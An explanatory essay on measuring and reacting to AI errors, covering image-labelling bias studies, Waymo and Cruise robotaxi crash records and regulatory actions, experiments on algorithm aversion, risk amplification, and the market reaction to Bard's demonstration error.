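*Gender Shades* did not test object labels, so it can't settle what happened to Alciné's photographs, and neither can a single error. If a tenth of the people in users' photos are black and the app makes the gorilla error equally often for everyone, a single error has a 10% chance of affecting a black person. Ten such errors in a random sample, all affecting black people, would be overwhelming evidence that the error rates differ. Ten errors collected from news reports would not be such strong evidence, because the same label on a white person might never have made the news. One of Kayser-Bril's colleagues, who is white, said Apple's software had labelled her children "Animal".

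A fair test therefore uses photographs of each group, chosen without regard to how the software labels them, and compares the error rates. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) did this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with any labels a developer supplies. The researchers gave it 10,000 photographs of faces and included "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" among the possible labels. CLIP assigned one of those four to 4.9% of all the faces, about 14% of the faces of Black people, and less than 8% of the faces in every other group. Chance can't explain so large a gap in a sample of this size.

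Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, ran a larger test at Meta with videos of more than 5,000 people. They counted a prediction as harmful if most of the model's top five labels came from a list made up of 18 primates, "pig" and "cockroach". Averaged over the models, this happened for 72.9% of videos of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. The rates are a poor guide to how a consumer app would perform, since the models had to choose from about a thousand labels, very few of which describe people. The gap between the groups is more informative. BLIP-2, a newer model that did better than CLIP on standard tests, had lower rates but a wider relative gap (44.5% against 6.7%). Larger versions of CLIP were also more confident in their harmful labels, which makes a confidence threshold less likely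 to remove them.

Another approach is to change only one feature of a picture, as AlgorithmWatch did with the hand and the thermometer. If the label changes with the skin tone over many pictures, the error is systematic. One pair is not enough, particularly when the software's output can vary for the same input. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, reproduced an offensive answer he had seen on Instagram, and did not get it when he replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu". But other users reported similar answers about other religions, and Mitra suspects that location, time and random sampling affect the result.

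Alciné wrote that the app made the error only in pictures of him with this friend, so his skin colour alone was not enough to cause it. Something about her face or the light at the concert may have mattered too. Several pictures from one evening also provide little more evidence than a single test. Google would have needed many photographs of both black people and white people in similar light to distinguish these possible causes.

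Developers could look for such errors before release. *FairTest*, published in October 2015, describes a program that lists the labels most strongly associated with each race. Its creators tried it on an off-the-shelf image tagger, using 1,405 pictures of black people and 1,243 of white people. The labels applied disproportionately to black people included "cattle", although none of the pictures showed farm animals. A search this size works only for fairly common errors. Even if "gorilla" had never appeared in the 1,405 pictures, the error rate could still have been about 0.2% by the rule of three, or more than 200,000 such labels in 100 million photographs.

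## Robotaxi crash rates and the reaction to single crashes

Errors by robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are much better documented than errors by Google Photos. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes data on its crashes and mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it operated in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars need no human supervision, but only in the places, road types and weather that make up their operational design domain.

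### Waymo's record

*From the road* (2026), a Waymo blog post from June, covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. In September, Waymo extended the comparison through June, bringing the total to 271.3 million miles. The table shows crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

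| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, the benchmark was about 58 crashes and Waymo had three. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is a very large improvement even at the low end.

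Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with a benchmark of 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals don't show which car hit which, but a robotaxi can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

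### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely by place. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

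Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles in crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. When a Waymo car crashes, the other car usually belongs to someone else, so the fair comparison is with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers. Using the number of crashes per mile instead would inflate Waymo's crash rate relative to that of human drivers by a factor of almost 1.8, since the average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles.

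People also fail to report many crashes, while Waymo must report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably understate its reductions slightly.

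Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data don't show when people drive. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. That can't explain most of the drop in injury crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much.

The benchmark covers all human driving, including driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average drivers, but it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

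### What outside studies find

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury-crash figure is very close to Waymo's own.

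The researchers began with crash reports that several companies had sent to NHTSA. They removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes on public roads, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They included any crash that set off an airbag, but not a scraped undercarriage. Of the 736 crashes, 22% met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles.

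The results differed by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes over a longer period, and its benchmark gives more weight to the city's riskier streets.

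Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims. Claims come closer to measuring fault, since a liability insurer normally pays when its own customer is at least partly to blame. According to Waymo, the study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Because Waymo took part, the study is a weaker independent check than the IIHS study.

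The main objections, as Quartz summarises them, are that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, that severe crashes are too rare to give large counts, and that the cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped. The first objection has been partly answered, because federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, anyone can download the data behind its comparison, and IIHS reached similar results. But companies don't have to publish their mileage, and Waymo is the only one in the IIHS study that did, so every crash rate still depends on Waymo's own mileage figures.

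The objection about mapped city roads limits where the result applies. The benchmark covers the same kinds of road in the same counties, so the comparison is fair for those places. It can't be extended to freeways, which it excludes, or to snow, because none of the cities gets much. Waymo's record leaves out the many conditions in which its cars don't drive, just as a language model's error rate may leave out the questions it didn't answer.

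### Why deaths are harder to judge

Deaths are so rare per mile that even 271 million miles can't settle the comparison. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. It used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the distance n must satisfy

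(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 275 million miles for 95% confidence.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in its five main areas by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, it must have passed RAND's figure of 275 million by early July. But that figure assumes no deaths, and *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports three fatal collisions involving a Waymo by late August. Nobody had judged Waymo to be at fault in any of them.

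Excluding deaths that a Waymo could not have prevented would tilt the comparison in the company's favour, because the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths that a blameless driver could not have prevented. For example, it is hard to see what a better driver than Waymo's could have done to prevent a death in Dallas in August. An SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and he fell into the opposite lane, where police said a Waymo hit him. The company said the car had already slowed to about 5 mph and that he struck its left rear, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*.

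If each of the three collisions killed one person, RAND's test requires about 711 million miles instead of 275 million. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need roughly two more years to meet that requirement, provided nobody else died.

Human drivers at RAND's rate would cause about 3.3 deaths in 300 million miles, which is close to Waymo's three, but three deaths are too few to show that Waymo is about as deadly as the average driver. They are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth of the human rate to 2.7 times it. The human rate also spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle in the collision, while Waymo's count sets the whole death against the miles of one robotaxi. In addition, the human rate includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

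Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations cover only crashes that people caused, they can't reveal a kind of crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

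The mileage total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo points out that splitting it by version would leave too few miles for each to draw conclusions. But an update can introduce a fault that could not have appeared in the earlier miles.

### The end of Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main American rival, lost its permits after a single collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

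Human error caused the first impact, and the second might have been hard for anyone to avoid. But a person who had just run someone over would normally get out and look. Cruise's software instead followed its rule for what to do after a collision and dragged the victim, which made the injuries worse.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed this.

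In January 2024, a law firm that Cruise had hired reported that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that internet problems probably kept the regulators from seeing it clearly. The firm found that the staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

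General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The California State Assembly still lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

The crash injured a woman and exposed a dangerous fault, which Cruise could correct with new software, but the company's incomplete disclosure made it hard for regulators to believe it about that fault or any other. A safety record is useful only if people trust the company to report its failures, so hiding one crash casts doubt on the whole record.

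It is harder to say which of the two ended Cruise. The DMV might have suspended the permits over the dragging alone, and General Motors had business reasons to leave. Cruise also had no public crash rate to put the incident in context. IIHS found 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but without Cruise's mileage it couldn't tell whether that number was high or low.

### Waymo's school bus recall and the child in Santa Monica

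Waymo's incidents have so far had milder consequences. In late 2025, its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children on or off. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

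Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 by updating their software. The company reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the roads while children travelled to and from school, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*.

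In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the installation was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved and had received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

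In at least one case, a human check failed along with the software, as happened with police face recognition. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a bus and asked a remote employee for help. The employee wrongly confirmed that no children were present, and the car drove on.

None of these violations affects Waymo's crash rate, because nobody was hit. The rate can stay low while a car repeatedly does something that will eventually injure a child. Nobody has published how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, so the 25 violations can't be converted to a rate. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, so the count alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than they are.

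Later that January, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. HeadTopics reports that the child, a nine-year-old girl, had climbed out of a car in a line of traffic and that the robotaxi was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Albeu reports that she came from behind a parked car and that the Waymo slowed considerably before it hit her.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might have driven slower than 17 mph, or might have hit the girl harder. Waymo kept its permits and continued to operate. The contrast with Cruise is only weak evidence that disclosure matters, because the girl's injuries were minor and the car did nothing as alarming as dragging someone.

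### Freeways, floods and a power cut

The most serious action against Waymo followed incidents in which nobody was hurt. The company began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It wrote in its recall filing that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

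Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, after a software update. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US Highway 101. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of this spread widely on social media. On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

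CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. How much evidence Waymo needs depends on the error rate the DMV will accept. By the rule of three, driving through 300 construction zones without a mistake would show only that the error rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the cars would have to drive through 30,000 without a mistake.

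Robotaxi fleets are prone to several cars failing in the same place. If a human driver misreads a construction zone, the next driver may well get it right, but every Waymo runs much the same software, so a fault in one car is likely to be present in thousands. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled in the streets. HeadTopics reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. A patient could die because an ambulance was delayed, but that death would not appear in Waymo's crash data.

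Waymo has handled some problems by restricting where its cars drive. After an empty car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, the company paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia and removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service areas. Removing a road immediately prevents the error there, much as deleting a label did for Google Photos. But Waymo has also been expanding where its cars can drive. In November 2025, the California DMV approved a large expansion that included San Diego and Sacramento, and each new city or type of road can bring new kinds of error.

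### Public reaction

Small incidents have also caused public anger. In October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat well known in its San Francisco neighbourhood, and weeks later another hit a small dog. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that locals protested and that Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, called for residents to vote on whether driverless cars may operate where they live.

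Headlines can make it hard to tell who caused a crash. In July 2026, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Multiple people injured in collision involving Waymo near downtown Los Angeles*. By Waymo's account, a speeding driver had hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck the robotaxi. The police had not yet established the cause. The headline was accurate, but someone who read nothing else could easily blame the Waymo. Experiments on how people judge a machine's mistakes may explain some of this reaction, though reporters also have a reason to mention robotaxis simply because they are new.

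California has given officials more ways to respond short of ending a service. Under rules adopted in April 2026, police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### How safe is safe enough?

Those who want robotaxis deployed as soon as they are safer than the average driver argue that more people will die if deployment is delayed. In an essay described by eWeek, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin noted that more than 39,000 Americans had died in motor vehicle crashes in the previous year. He compared Waymo's results to those of a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo.

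Waymo estimated in June 2026 that its cars prevented about 13 injury crashes a week and one serious crash every eight days. At those rates, if the whole service stopped for a year and average drivers made the same trips, there would be about 680 more injury crashes, 46 of them serious. The victims would not know that a robotaxi might have spared them, so they would not protest the shutdown or appear in viral videos about it. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which deploying self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

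This argument depends on robotaxi miles replacing miles driven by people. If Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, it could drive up to 5.6 miles for each of those miles it replaces before the number of injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have made, adds some risk and removes little or none.

Others would require a company to put a limit on new kinds of failure before it expands. The DMV's freeway ban is close to this position because the DMV based it on a recurring error rather than a crash rate. An average crash rate includes only failures that have already happened, and a fault in shared software could affect thousands of cars at once. If Waymo prevents 46 serious crashes a year, a fault that caused 500 serious crashes once a decade would more than cancel the benefit, but it would not occur in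 nine years out of ten.

The fixes for construction zones and school buses have also proved incomplete or are suspected to be. The people at risk from a new failure may not be the ones who benefit. Road workers gain little from safer intersections if robotaxis drive into the lanes where they work. A low overall error rate can hide errors that mostly affect these workers, just as it can hide face recognition errors that mostly affect one group.

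No amount of testing can rule out a failure that nobody has imagined, so the demand to limit every new kind of failure is impossible to meet. New human drivers don't have to meet it. The demand is more reasonable when applied to known failures and to each type of road separately. On city streets in its five main areas, Waymo has strong evidence of fewer injuries than with human drivers, and stopping the service there would probably hurt more people than it would protect. On freeways, Waymo's cars have repeated a dangerous error after a recall meant to fix it, and the company has published no comparison with human drivers.

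The California DMV took Waymo's cars off freeways but left them on city streets. If the cars also crash less often than human drivers on freeways, some riders who now travel with a human driver will be hurt because of the ban. Neither the DMV nor its critics can show how many without a published freeway crash rate.

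## Experiments on how people react to one machine error

Regulators and riders who turn against robotaxis after a crash may be reacting to the company's conduct and the news coverage as well as to the error. Researchers can isolate the effect of errors in experiments by showing a machine's mistakes to one randomly chosen group but not to another, then comparing how many people in each group are willing to rely on it.

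### Betting on a model or on oneself

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

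Three of the four groups of participants started with a practice round of 15 applicants and learned the true results. One group saw the model's forecasts, one made its own, and one did both. The fourth group skipped the practice round. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

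In a later study, 1,036 people online ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. *Reproducing the original findings* and Collins's *An example data analysis* recalculated the results of these two studies from the original data. The table shows the share of participants who bet on the model.

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Business students | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
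| Own only | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| Model's only | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model's forecasts greatly reduced the share of people who chose it, but seeing their own errors did not significantly change people's choices. Across the five studies, the model did better in the practice round than 83% of the people who saw both its forecasts and their own errors. Even the people it outperformed were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

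The model would have earned the business-school participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Seeing the model err also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecasts, so pride doesn't fully explain why participants gave up the extra money.

### What the participants learned from the errors

Participants in these experiments saw the machine make many mistakes, although the experiments are often cited as evidence that people abandon a machine after one. The business-school model came within 5 percentiles of the true result only about 18% of the time, and its average error in the practice round was 23 percentiles. Answering 50 every time would have given an average error of 25 if the applicants' true results were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

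Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to come within 5 percentiles 47% of the time. This was too optimistic, so those who saw it perform had good reason to think less of it. But among participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own, 77% made the mistake of betting on themselves, the worse forecaster, even though the group estimated that the model would come that close 37% of the time and that they would do so 32% of the time.

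Participants may also have lost more confidence in the model than in the human forecasters because they expected more of it at the start. In the airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got about 6 right and people about 2, so the model fell further short of expectations. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people tolerate errors less from algorithms than from humans. Disappointed expectations could explain part of that difference, but not why most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

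In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to use it. The assumption is correct for a model that is no longer being trained.

People may also trust a machine more than a person after each has corrected a mistake. Sun and Cryder (2020), in *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, gave 761 people scenarios from six fields in which either an algorithm or a person made a mistake and then corrected it. Participants were more willing to trust the algorithm. The choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake, so they are weaker evidence than the bets.

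*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst and his colleagues, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in the six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*. People followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates about a picture and forecasting which songs would be popular.

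This is compatible with the earlier results, since 65% of the business-school participants also chose the model before they had seen it err. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

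Reviews of the wider literature suggest that neither attitude is universal. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, then about 44% of the time a randomly chosen person judging an AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person judging the human alternative, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion varies with context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

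*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment. It draws on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. For example, people tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings.

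These reviews mostly measure how people feel about AI in general, so they can't show how much one error changes those feelings. A person may prefer an algorithm at first and still abandon it after a failure faster than they would abandon a human adviser.

### Reactions to errors by generative AI

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested reactions to a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and saw one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

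The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, a risk-neutral person's best bid is the chance of success times $0.50. The last column below is calculated as if the tool would keep failing at the rate participants had seen.

| Error rate seen | Average bid | Best bid at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
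| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors lowered bids by only 6 cents, while the tool's value on this assumption fell by 20 cents. Participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have expected to write them badly. If they expected bad instructions to spoil 40% of otherwise successful attempts, the right bid would be $0.27 after one error but $0.15 after five. A weak reaction could still be reasonable for someone with a firm opinion of AI tools, because ten diagrams are a small sample.

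Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But another study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), reports that people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. A person who can't do simple sums probably can't do algebra either, but an AI that fails an easy task may still be good at harder ones.

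People may keep relying on a chatbot even when it is often wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful language model persuaded participants 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. This rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when participants were already very confident and had received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful.

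In another experiment, participants relied on language models 83% of the time from the first trial. They relied less on a model with a mixed record than on a helpful one, but a mixed record did not significantly reduce their reliance on human advisers, much as Dietvorst and colleagues found. Yet even the model with the mixed record persuaded more people than the helpful humans did, so people can lose more trust in a machine than in a person and still trust the machine more.

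People's reported trust may also differ from their behavior. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experience with a language model's false statements had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. One participant had become "a bit suspicious" but did not use ChatGPT any less.

### When one system's failure counts against another

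An error can also reduce trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023). In one, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas, whose state-funded home care had dropped from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had.

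Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. With stories about other public services, the gap was also about half a point, both in a nationally representative sample and among people with technical training or jobs.

These three experiments did not include people who rated the second algorithm without reading about a failure, so some of the gap could reflect lower expectations of algorithms from the start. In a further experiment, the researchers told all 502 participants that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate on average. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77, and people's knowledge of AI did not significantly affect it.

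Participants in that experiment also rated algorithms as more alike than people, and this statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. Longoni and colleagues then tested the explanation by telling some participants that the failing system belonged to a varied group. This eliminated the gap, which is better evidence for the explanation than a correlation between two ratings.

They doubt that government systems are similar to one another, because agencies build their own or buy them from different suppliers. But some of these systems might share a supplier, so some pairs may be similar even if others aren't.

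Losing confidence in a machine is also different from blaming it. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people responded less negatively to a company when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did. They also cite studies in which people considered it more permissible for an automated vehicle to harm pedestrians than for a human driver to do so. Someone could therefore blame a robotaxi less than a human driver for a crash and still be less willing to ride in one.

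### Accidents as signals

Researchers noticed long before modern AI that the harm an accident does is a poor guide to how strongly the public reacts. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that the reaction also depends on the accident's signal value, or how much it seems to reveal about future danger. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have much larger consequences if people take it as a sign that nobody has the risk under control.

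Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, but it led to tighter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power, which cost the industry a great deal. He found that people's concern about a hazard depended largely on how much they dreaded it and how poorly they thought it was understood. AI systems can seem poorly understood even to their developers, so under this theory people would react strongly to AI accidents.

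In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues described how people react to an accident. News organisations, government agencies, campaigners and people in ordinary conversation pass on information about the event, and each can make the danger seem larger or smaller. Heavy coverage, public disagreement between experts and dramatic images tend to make it seem larger. The reaction can then spread to the rest of an industry through lost sales, lawsuits and new rules.

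The same process can make a risk seem smaller. Most car crashes receive little coverage because they are so familiar, although together they kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. By contrast, the dispute over what Cruise had disclosed made its collision a larger story, much as newsworthiness drew attention to the Google Photos label.

A theory of how concern spreads can't establish how much concern is appropriate, and amplified concern isn't necessarily exaggerated. Three Mile Island exposed weaknesses in operator training and control-room design that also existed at other plants, so there was good reason for stricter rules elsewhere.

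### Alphabet's shares and the Bard error

Share prices are one measure of what an error costs a company. On 8 February 2023, Reuters reported a mistake in a promotional demonstration of Bard, Google's new chatbot. Bard had claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

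Economists use an event study to estimate how much of such a fall is unusual. They compare the share's return with the return that its past relationship to the market would predict:

unusual return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average return when the market does not move, and β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. The US market fell by about 1.1% that day. If α is 0 and β is 1, the unusual return is −7.7% + 1.1% = −6.6%, equivalent to about $86 billion.

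This calculation removes the effect of the general fall in the market, but not of other news about Google. On the same day, the company held an event in Paris about its plans for AI in search, which many observers found disappointing. Microsoft had presented a version of Bing with a chatbot the day before. Investors may have been reacting mainly to the prospect that Google would lose part of its search business, and may have seen the telescope error as one sign that it had rushed its response.

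The Bard error probably contributed to Alphabet's $100 billion loss, but the whole loss can't be attributed to it. The following week, reports showed that Microsoft's own demonstration had also contained errors, including wrong figures from company accounts, but Microsoft's shares had no one-day fall of similar size. Alphabet's loss didn't measure users' trust either, since Google's AI Overviews later became very widely used.

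Event studies of many AI incidents can average out some of the effect of unrelated news. Suppose a company's abnormal daily return typically varies by 2 percentage points. A single incident would then have to move the price by about 4% to stand out from chance, while an average over 100 independent incidents could reveal an effect of 0.4%. Averaging does not help if incidents tend to coincide with other bad news, such as a regulator opening an investigation.

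Such a study also needs a list of incidents, usually taken from news reports, so it measures the cost of publicised errors rather than of all errors. If a publicised error costs a company $1 billion and one error in a million is publicised, the average reputational cost is $1,000 per error.

### Is the reaction mistaken?

How far one failure should change an estimate depends on how many uses it took to produce it. Suppose someone's earlier experience of a system is equivalent to one failure in 1,000 uses. After one more failure, a simple Bayesian estimate of the error rate adds the new evidence to the old:

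new estimate = (1 + 1) / (1,000 + new uses)

| New uses in which the one failure occurred | New estimate of the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% |

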